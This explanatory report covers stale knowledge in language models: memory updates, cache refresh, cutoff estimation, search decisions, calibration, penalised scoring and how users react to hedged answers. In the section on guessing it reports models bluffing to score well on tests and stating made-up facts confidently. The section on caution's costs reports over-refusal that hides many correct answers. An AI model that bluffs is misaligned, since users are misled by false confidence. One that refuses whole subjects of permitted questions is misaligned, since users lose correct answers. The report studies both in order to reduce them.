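Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured similarity in 98 labelled pairs of statements. Contradictions averaged 0.81 similarity to the original statement, and paraphrases averaged 0.80. A contradiction can change just one number, which is a smaller edit than rewording the sentence. A system therefore can't use a similarity threshold to decide which facts to replace, because the threshold would also treat many harmless paraphrases as changes.

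Yadav's product, MemStrata, uses a rule instead. It breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session", "timeout" and "1800 seconds". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, MemStrata marks the old value as outdated and stops retrieving it. The old statement stays in the records, so a future version could answer questions about the past.

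To test the rule, Yadav wrote 90 pairs of statements about software. The statements in each pair differed only in one value, and neither contained a word such as "old" or "deprecated", so only the order in which they entered the store showed which was current. Leaving out such words matters because one ordinary system had relied on an "outdated" label in an earlier test, and its accuracy fell by 14 points when the label was removed.

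A small model with ordinary retrieval answered 20–43% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of change, and often declined to answer. When it had to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time. This rate was lowest for software versions, where the model could treat the higher number as the newer one. With MemStrata's rule, accuracy was 95–100% and the old value appeared in at most 3% of answers.

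The comparison favours MemStrata because ordinary retrieval had no information about the order of the statements and could only guess. Storing a date with each statement would have provided that information. The statements were also very regular, and MemStrata broke down about 97% of them correctly, compared with about 44% on messier text.

The rule has a more serious weakness for facts from the open web, where the last page collected may not be the most up to date. If a crawler reads the pharmacy's own website on Monday and an old directory on Tuesday, the rule replaces the right number with the wrong one. It can also discard a correct price if two plans have different prices and the system treats them as one product. The rule works best when every update comes from one trusted source, as with a company's own settings.

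### How often a stored copy needs refreshing

Fetching live data for every question can be slow, so many systems keep a temporary copy, called a cache. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) studied how these copies go out of date. The researchers simulated a company's software licences day by day and recorded every change in a ledger, so they could look up the correct value at any moment. They counted an answer as stale if it was wrong when the system gave it but had been right when the system last refreshed the data. This definition separates errors caused by an old copy from errors made by the model.

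They asked 180 questions with scheduled refreshing switched on, and again with it off. One day after the system had built its cache, both versions gave the same seven stale answers. After 28 days, they gave 4 and 45:

| Kind of data | Refreshed every | Stale answers with refreshing | Stale answers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of users | day | 0 | 15 |
| Who holds which licence | day | 0 | 10 |
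| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The contract data were 29 days old in both versions but caused no stale answers, because contracts seldom changed. The risk of a stale answer depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, so a developer who knows how often each kind of data changes can set its refresh interval to match. After 28 days, the system was still only 65% accurate with refreshing, compared with 37% without it. Most of the remaining errors were on questions the system had no prepared way to look up. The data were artificial and Singh and colleagues tested only one model, so the counts themselves won't carry over to real companies.

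### A price in a cache

Suppose a shopping assistant copies a shop's price list every Monday morning. It records a kettle at €49. On Wednesday the shop raises the price to €55, and on Thursday a customer asks what the kettle costs. The assistant searches, finds the right product in its copy and answers €49. The search worked, but the copy was three days old. A better model would give the same answer, because the new price isn't in the copy.

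The customer may also wait before buying. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, combine the two delays in one formula:

chance that the value still holds = e^(−λa) × e^(−λd)

Here a is the age of the data when the assistant answers, d is the time from the answer until the user acts on it, and λ is the rate of change. The decay is the same as in the earlier formula for a model's cutoff, with λ = ln 2 / h, where h is the time in which half the values change. Fresher data bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't change the second.

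The table applies the formula to two kinds of prices. It assumes that customers ask at random times between refreshes and buy three days after asking.

| How the assistant gets the price | Wrong when given, h = 3 months | Wrong at purchase, h = 3 months | Wrong when given, h = 1 week | Wrong at purchase, h = 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy refreshed weekly | 2.6% | 4.8% | 28% | 46% |
| Copy refreshed daily | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 29% |
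| Live lookup | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 26% |

A weekly refresh may be enough for the kettle if its price changes slowly. For the prices that change faster, a daily refresh removes most of the errors at the time of the answer, but more than a quarter of the prices are wrong three days later. Only a second check just before the purchase can catch those errors.

### When a fact changes after the answer

The same problem affects assistants that make plans or carry out tasks. In an example by Merimi and colleagues, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant to go to at 20:30, and the assistant makes a good choice. At 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, so a simple search for the restaurant's name would miss the notice.

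The researchers tested several models on invented decisions and news. In the hardest set, half of the 128 decisions needed to change. Every model scored exactly 50% when it had perfect information at the time of the decision and none afterwards. Using keyword search to match incoming news to each decision raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 79%. Its score rose to 91% when Claude also listed, at the time of each decision, the events that would spoil the plan, such as problems with a substation, and the system searched for those too.

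Once the decisive notice arrived, the models changed their choice in at least 91% of cases. Weaker models also changed plans that were still good. When the only news was related but harmless, Claude kept all 64 plans that should stand, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% and Ministral 8B kept 19%. These two models dropped every plan when the disruption would end before the activity began. More news therefore helps only if the model also checks when each change takes effect.

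### What a live official source can and cannot fix

A live official source is one that the responsible organisation keeps current, such as a shop's own price system. An assistant that consults it avoids most of the choices that open web search involves:

| Problem when answering from memory | With a live official source | With open web search |
|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | Solved | Solved if a good page exists; otherwise the model may copy a bad one |
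| The model stored the fact but can't recall it | Solved | Usually solved |
| The value changed after the cutoff | Solved | Becomes a choice between old and new pages |
| Two things share a name | Remains unless the question or source separates them | Remains, and the better-known one may crowd out the other |
| The value changes after the answer | Remains until the next check | Remains until the next check |

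The first three rows assume that the assistant consults the source and that the source is right. A live source is practical for shop prices because the seller sets them and has a reason to keep them correct. A village pharmacy may not have a live source, in which case the assistant has to decide whether to believe the pharmacy's old website or a newer directory.

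## Can a model tell which facts are likely to have changed?

Most assistants decide question by question whether to search, so they need some idea of how likely a remembered answer is to have changed. The decay formula for a model's cutoff shows what such an estimate requires:

chance that the answer has changed = 1 − 2^(−(T − L)/h)

- h is the time in which half of all facts of that kind change.
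- T is today's date.
- L is the date at which the model's information about the fact ends. The training cutoff is a rough value for L. A better one would be the date of the last thing the model learned about that particular fact.

The table shows how mistakes in these inputs affect the estimate sixteen months after the cutoff, for the office-holders and shop prices from the earlier example:

| Inputs | Office-holders (h = 48 months) | Shop prices (h = 3 months) |
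|---|---|---|
| All correct | 21% | 98% |
| Rate of change four times too slow | 6% | 60% |
| Cutoff a year too early | 33% | over 99% |
| Cutoff mistaken for today's date | 0% | 0% |

If a model's estimate of its training cutoff is too early, it will run needless searches. Mistaking the cutoff for today's date is much worse, because the estimated chance that a fact has changed is then zero for every kind of fact, and the estimate never prompts a search.

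### How fast a kind of fact changes

Good models can usually separate facts that change from facts that don't. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. Twelve models then sorted the test questions after seeing ten examples. The best two, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, scored about 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, and a few small models did worse than random guessing. A small classifier the researchers trained just for this task scored 0.91.

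The classifier wrongly labeled the number of Stephen King's works as permanent and the area of Liechtenstein as changing. The second kind of mistake was twice as common, so a search system that relied on this classifier would probably search needlessly more often than it would skip a necessary search. Some questions can't be classified by their wording alone. For example, a dead author's list of works is complete, so classifying a question about the number of an author's works requires knowing whether the author is alive.

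A model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor substitute for such a classifier. Across eleven models, uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.35) with whether the answer changes. This fits the earlier finding that models often give outdated answers confidently.

Still, models process the two kinds of fact differently. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that six models' confidence, internal representations and response to updates varied with whether a fact can change. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that changeable facts are easier to update. But a classifier based on *MuLan*'s examples scored only 0.34 on the users' questions. Pletenev and colleagues suspect that the examples oversimplify, since they treat some changeable relations as permanent, such as which cities are twinned.

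Estimating the rate of change is harder than answering yes or no. Piryani and colleagues gave six open models the questions in RecencyQA, their dataset, and asked them to put each question in one of the dataset's twelve classes. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time. The best model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the right class for 52% of the questions and came within one class for 79%.

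The answer key limits what these scores can show. Each label is the most common of 13 answers from another model, Llama 3.3, and nobody measured how often the answers really changed. When students labelled 240 of the questions, their majority choice matched the key 76% of the time, so even a careful person would score well below 100%. An error of one class can also matter, because the adjacent classes "within a day" and "within a few days" differ severalfold, about as much as the error in the table's second row.

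Models have particular trouble when the rate of change depends on circumstances, as with the Olympic medal table. For each such question, Piryani and colleagues described two situations with different correct classes. Gemma chose the right class in 47% of the first situations and 45% of the second, but in both for only 15% of the questions. If its successes were independent, that figure would have been 21%. The lower figure suggests that Gemma often gave the same class in both situations, which makes at least one answer wrong.

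### Where the model's own knowledge ends

When asked for their training cutoff, models often give a date that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues list the answers of 34 models next to the dates when their accuracy on news questions dropped. At least ten gave a date more than a year before their last drop in accuracy, and none gave one more than a year after it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years too early.

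Training text gives a model poor evidence of its own cutoff. People keep writing about a month for years, so text collected for training contains much less about the last few months than text collected later would. Web crawls also include old versions of pages, which further increases the share of text from earlier years. Documents that mention a model's cutoff are about earlier models, because the new one doesn't exist yet. September 2021 was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned that date from text about ChatGPT or written by it.

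Verb tense is one good clue in the text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compared how likely the next word was to be in the past tense ("was" or "were") with how likely it was to be in the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). Across 13 models without chat training, the year in which the past tense stopped being more likely was on average only ten months from the true training cutoff.

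Asking models directly for the current year gave a much worse result. Two OLMo 2 models had training text up to 2023, but before fine-tuning, one model's answers averaged 2011 and the other's 2016. The most common years after the word "In" in their training text were 2008 and 2010. The models had learned roughly when that text ended but didn't use this when asked directly.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models know which individual values they have learned. They collected 2,226 American facts with dates from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model first picked each value from a short list. It then picked from a list that showed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess with "I do not know this value". When measuring accuracy, the researchers left out numbers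 that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. A model picking at random would be right about 27% of the time.

GPT-5 was less accurate, and claimed to know the answer less often, on facts from after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. It almost always chose "I do not know" for these later facts. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell to chance accuracy on facts from after mid-2021 but still claimed to know the answers for facts up to early 2023. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's last drop came in September 2023. A single cutoff can't describe what this model knows, because its knowledge of prices and statistics ends long before its knowledge of news.

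GPT-5 also often chose "I do not know" for values it could identify. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%, and for share prices the figures were 59% and 5%. These answers may still be truthful, because a model can recognise a price among four options without being able to produce it to the cent. A system that searched whenever GPT-5 chose "I do not know" would make many searches for values the model could already recognise, but would miss few that the model didn't know.

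### Today's date and the time since the last check

A model's weights can't contain today's date, so someone has to supply it. If nobody does, the model's cutoff is a bad guess at the date. For example, if people use Claude Fable 5 at a steady rate until its earliest retirement date, they will ask their questions about ten months after its cutoff on average.

After fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave 2023 as the current year no matter how the researchers asked. The fine-tuning data largely determined that answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the data and repeated the fine-tuning, the smaller model gave 2223.

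A date in the system prompt is easier to change, but its effect is limited. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model with the year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 years. It repeated the right year 95% of the time, but its verb tenses changed at the right year less than 2% of the time. A newer model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, always gave the right year and changed tense correctly for 53% of the years. So a model can state today's date correctly and still write about last year as if it were in the future.

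Qian and colleagues found a similar split when they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event. The share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed (76% and 75%).

An answer can also go out of date during a conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent (an assistant that can use tools such as a search engine or a booking system) for a share price at nine o'clock and again at noon. The first answer is still in the conversation, but it is three hours old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 1,864 such conversations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had already found, and the researchers kept only the roughly 3,000 cases in which the judges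 clearly favoured one choice.

They scored agents with a balanced average:

score = ½ × (share of needed checks made + share of needless checks avoided)

An agent scores 50% if it always checks or never checks. Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see how much time had passed. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models checked more often when they had timestamps, whether or not a check was needed. They also checked more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages to judge how much time had passed.

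The Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their written reasoning, which helps explain this. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts included timestamps, and at most 16% included any word about time. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. Training on the judges' choices greatly improved small open models, so agents can learn this skill.

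Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can reason well about dates when the task requires it. In one test by Merimi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed 75 earlier decisions using all the news since then, including notices that took effect too late to matter, and got every decision right. But the system prompted it to review each decision, while an agent in an ordinary conversation has to notice without a prompt that its information is old.

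### When the model learned a particular fact

The latest page about one pharmacy in a model's training data may date from 2019, and the latest page about another from 2025. If the model could distinguish the two cases, it could use a separate value of L for each. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether a model keeps any trace of when it learned something.

Researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless string of letters, so the model couldn't use what it already knew about the person. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small Llama model on one group after another. Then they asked the model about each string in a new wording, such as "What does … mean?", and recorded its internal activity.

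The average activity for the six groups fell along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier, trained on some of the people and tested on others, distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish. When the researchers retrained the model on an early group, that group moved to the recent end of the line, so the trace mainly reflects the latest exposure. Differences in the model's confidence could not fully explain this trace.

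Researchers can read the trace, but the model may not use it. In a two-group version of the experiment, the model could name the right group for 80% of new strings, but only after extra training on that task. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the trace when they answer ordinary questions. To show that, researchers would have to alter the trace and see whether the answers change.

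The trace is also weak for individual facts. In another version of the experiment, the two stages of training used different questions about the same people. The classifier correctly identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data erased even that trace. The same problem applies to a pharmacy's phone number, because the model's training data may include a recent page about the pharmacy that doesn't mention the number.

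Even a perfect record of training order would not show how old most facts are, because developers normally shuffle the main training text. A model can train on a page from 2015 after one from 2025. Training order could be more useful for facts that developers add later in dated batches.

### When awareness leads to a search

A model whose training data ended in January can estimate how likely a kettle's price is to have changed by December, but it still has only the old price. That estimate helps only if it leads the assistant to search, date its answer or decline to answer.

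GPT-4o's decision to search already depended strongly on whether the answer to a question changes. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to it through its website, half of them about changing facts, and recorded when it searched. Its decision to search had a correlation of 0.66 with the linguists' labels and 0.77 with the classifier's predictions, compared with at most 0.36 for measures of uncertainty. If it searched for about half of the questions, its decisions matched the labels about 83% of the time and the predictions about 89% of the time. The mismatches would include both missed and needless searches.

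How precise the estimate has to be depends on the cost of checking. If a search always gives the right value, it is worth making when:

chance that the answer has changed > cost of the search / cost of an outdated answer

In Kale's tests, searching cost about one cent per question. If an outdated answer costs the user a dollar, searching is worthwhile once the chance that the answer is outdated exceeds 1%, and the office-holders reach that threshold three weeks after the cutoff. The assistant should then search for almost everything except permanent facts, so a yes-or-no classifier is nearly as useful as an exact rate of change. If checking is slow and costs a fifth as much as an outdated answer, the shop prices reach the threshold after one month and the office-holders after fifteen, so the assistant needs to know the rate.

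Changeability is only one reason to search. Pletenev and colleagues measured how well Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, answered both kinds of question with and without a passage containing the answer. Their figures make it possible to calculate what three search rules would achieve if every search found such a passage:

| Test set | Questions about changing facts | Never search | Search only for changing facts | Always search |
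|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 39% | 44% | 66% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 36% | 40% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 66% | 66% | 74% |

Searching only for changing facts gives up most of the possible gain, because this small model also lacks many facts that never change. But if the model always searched, about two thirds of its searches in TriviaQA would be for questions it already answers correctly. The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding newer values, because the passages support the test sets' original answers. A larger model would gain less from searching for permanent facts.

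On its own, the classifier's score did no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones in six test sets. Adding it to measures of uncertainty changed the best result by between −0.02 and +0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The village pharmacy, for example, may keep the same phone number for twenty years. Under a rule based only on how often a fact changes, the assistant would answer from memory, although the model may never have stored the number.

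## How should a model say that an answer may be wrong or out of date?

When an assistant answers from memory, "I'm not sure" can mean two things. The model may never have learned the right value, as with the phone number of a village pharmacy, or it may have learned a value that has since changed, as with the price of a kettle. The user needs to know which, because the next step depends on it.

For the pharmacy, the model should say that it doesn't know the number, and either search for it or suggest where to look. Adding a date to a guess wouldn't help, because an invented number is no more likely to have been right on that date. For the kettle, the model can say "It cost €49 in January 2026, but the price may have changed." The user then has a rough idea of the price and knows what to check.

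A single confidence figure hides this difference, because it combines both doubts:

chance that the answer is right now = chance that the model had the right value × chance that the value still holds

The second factor is the survival rate from the decay formula. The table gives illustrative figures for three questions, and "dated" means the model states the value as of its training cutoff.

| Question | Right at the cutoff | Unchanged since | Undated answer is right | Dated answer is right |
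|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year of an obscure museum | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Price of a kettle | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Holder of a well-known office | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

All three undated answers are equally likely to be right. Adding a date makes the claim about the office-holder certain, but it doesn't make the claim about the museum any more likely to be right. A dated claim can be true when the undated one is false. For example, in June 2025, "Olaf Scholz is the German chancellor" was false, but "Olaf Scholz was the German chancellor in April 2025" was true.

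### Why the usual tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore has a higher expected score than an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know", even if each extra guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise their models for such tests teach them to bluff.

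Researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up information. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit whenever the search finds nothing useful. In one informal trial, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

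Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula yields 3. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

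Stating the threshold t lets one model suit several purposes, answering freely when mistakes would do little harm and rarely when they would do serious harm. Testers can also check whether the model's errors fall as t rises. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence. They support the proposal with calculations of expected scores, but don't test whether it would change how developers train models.

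At t = 0.75, an undated price for the kettle has a 40% chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. The model should therefore search if it can, and should not present the remembered price as current. If it can't search, it can abstain or give the price with its date. The dated price has an 80% chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. For the museum, a dated answer still has an expected score of −1.4, so the model should search or abstain.

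Scoring dated answers in this way goes beyond the original proposal, which includes only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". The grader would also have to decide how old a value can be and still help the user, because otherwise a model could earn points for giving the price of a kettle in 1990.

### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A threshold works only if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their basic training on text. *Post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer, can make their calibration worse.

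Huang and colleagues measured the damage in *The Alignment Paradox* by asking five models about 22,000 factual questions, many of them from PopQA, before and after post-training. Their counts give the share of confident answers (those with an average probability of at least 95%) that were wrong:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4% | 25% |
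| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 4% | 23% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. This overstates the loss of calibration, because the models also became more confident in their right answers. The shares in the table, which account for this, still rose by a factor of 3 to 10.

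The researchers attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but their figures don't clearly support this. Removing the formatting that marks a text as a chat cut confident errors by 47–83% in three models, although the models still made 4 to 14 times as many as before post-training. Both formatting and weights contributed to the increase, and formatting accounted for more of it than the weights did in two of the three models.

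Post-training also made a common way of detecting guesses ineffective, which is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A measure of agreement scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones before post-training and 0.51 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. In 68% of the confident errors, the model kept repeating the same wrong name.

Fixes applied when the question is asked, such as warning the model in the prompt or asking it to review its answer, removed at most about 8% of confident errors while keeping nearly all the right answers. Changing post-training worked better. The researchers limited how strongly it could push the model towards a preferred answer that the model had little basis for. In Mistral, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

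The study tested only small open models, and it measured the probabilities they assign to words, not the confidence they express to users. Still, an assistant that used such probabilities to decide how much doubt to express would state many invented facts without warning.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

One prominent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already subtracts points for errors. Released in October 2026, it has 3,000 specialist questions and doesn't allow search. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points. This scoring matches a threshold of t = 0.5.

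Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, with 46. The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how often two of these models were wrong, and what the same answers would score under stricter thresholds:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
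|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is more useful than Gemini 4 Carbon to someone who can easily check an answer, and less useful to someone who can't. The last two columns are hypothetical because Fable 5.1 might decline more questions if its instructions stated a higher penalty.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines nearly every question it can't answer. In earlier 2026 results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only one billion parameters. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three,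 so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily abstain when it should. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that GPT-OSS-120B did poorly in the benchmark's first results because it gave so many wrong answers, even though it did well on a broad index of abilities.

That broad index now includes the kind of incentive Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. A developer can therefore improve a widely watched score by teaching a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. None of the published measures rewards a model for saying what date its answer applies to when the answer may have changed since.

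### What caution costs

Every threshold also withholds correct answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and the threshold is 75%. By abstaining, it avoids 40 wrong answers and withholds 60 right ones. Abstaining scores better under the scoring rule, because the wrong answers would lose 3 points each, or 120 in total, and the right ones would earn only 60. A user settling a pub quiz might still prefer to get the answers, but someone calling a pharmacy about a medicine would probably accept the abstentions.

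A model that gives only its confident answers can withhold many correct ones. Based on the results in *The Alignment Paradox*, Mistral before post-training would answer 11% of the questions under this rule, with few errors, but withhold 80% of the answers it had right. After post-training, it would withhold 55% of its right answers, and a quarter of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of what heavily safety-trained models could answer. A developer who trains a model to refuse more often needs to check which questions it refuses. Users lose little if the model mainly declines questions it would have got wrong, but they lose many correct answers if it declines whole subjects.

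A partial answer can avoid some of this loss. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" instead of an exact birthday. This works for dates, prices and lengths, but not for phone numbers.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

Hedges such as "perhaps" can make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, according to earlier research reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024). But readers trusted hedged descriptions of medical research more than unhedged ones, possibly because they expect some uncertainty there. Readers may likewise accept a warning that a price could be out of date, but find the same warning about the capital of France evasive.

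Real conversations suggest that general hedges change users' behaviour only slightly. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied about 369,000 cases in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. Users asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging") in 29% of them, and otherwise simply carried on ("accepting"). The table shows how much higher the ratio of each reaction to accepting was when an answer had a given feature:

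| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Words of uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| Advice to check or confirm | +23% | +24% |
| A web address | +73% | +86% |
| A refusal | +83% | +109% |

These are associations, not proven effects, because chatbots may hedge or cite sources more often on contested subjects. The records also don't include users' clicks on links or their own searches. In technical conversations, users checked answers more but challenged them less when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, so the same hedge may work differently depending on the task.

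People say they check answers more often than these records suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young users and found that they read a confidence percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. "40% sure" may therefore confuse users even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Users also can't tell from the percentage whether the model may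 have recalled the fact incorrectly or the fact may have changed since the model learned it.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. The experiment measured opinions of a prepared example, not what people do with answers to their own questions, and no version included a date.

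### Specific warnings or a warning on every answer?

A notice that appears under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes," doesn't show which answers are wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the notice also appears under the 90 correct ones, so people may learn to ignore it.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and warns only about the 20 most likely to be wrong or outdated. If those 20 include 8 of the errors, an answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong and one without has a 2.5% chance, so the warning is worth acting on. The warning's usefulness depends on how well the model can identify facts that are rare or likely to have changed. The two errors without a warning may also become more harmful, because users will trust those answers more.

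The arithmetic behind selective warnings is sound, but these studies didn't compare them with a permanent notice. More detailed warnings can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks at three levels of detail in a large experiment. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Marks on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final decisions.

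A specific warning should give the reason for the doubt and a way to resolve it, and it should be short enough that people will read it. An example is "This price is from January 2026; check the shop's website before you buy." An experiment could test whether such a warning leads more people to check than a general notice does.

### Choosing the form of the warning

The best form depends on which doubt applies and on whether the assistant has looked the fact up:

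| Form | Example | Suits | Main weakness | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "It cost €49 in January 2026." | A well-known value that may have changed | Doesn't help if the model never knew the value | Reasoned only |
| Source with its date | "The shop's price list of 1 December gives €49." | A value the assistant looked up | The page may be wrong, and people may not open it | Experiments on sources, but not on their dates |
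| Range | "Probably between €40 and €60." | Values where an estimate is useful | Useless for phone numbers and names | Reasoned only |
| Pointer to the authority | "The pharmacy's own website should list its number." | Exact values that the user can check | Costs the user time, and the site may be outdated | Advice to check goes with more checking, but the cause is unclear |
| Abstention | "I don't know the pharmacy's number." | Values the model probably never learned | Withholds some right answers | Refusals go with more challenges, but the cause is unclear |

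If a model's training cutoff is January 2026 and it answers "As of January 2026, the price is €49," it claims that the price was current that month. But it may have learned the price from a page written in 2019. Unless the model has evidence of when the price was current, a more accurate wording is "The last price I know of is €49, and it may date from before January 2026." The developer also has to supply the cutoff and today's date, because models are often wrong about both.

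Users can inspect a source only if the answer names it. A phrase such as "according to official figures" makes an answer sound checked but doesn't identify a source they can look up. Biswas and Lin detected language that appeals to research, experts or reports in 32% of answers, and a web address in 1.3%. A small check suggests that the correct detections of such language cover only about 21% of answers, and the saved records may have lost some links, but the gap is still large.

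Showing a source can create false trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who opened the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, so that they wouldn't have to search a whole page. For a fact that changes often, the excerpt should include the page's date, so that a user can see, for example, that the directory listing a pharmacy's phone number is seven years old.
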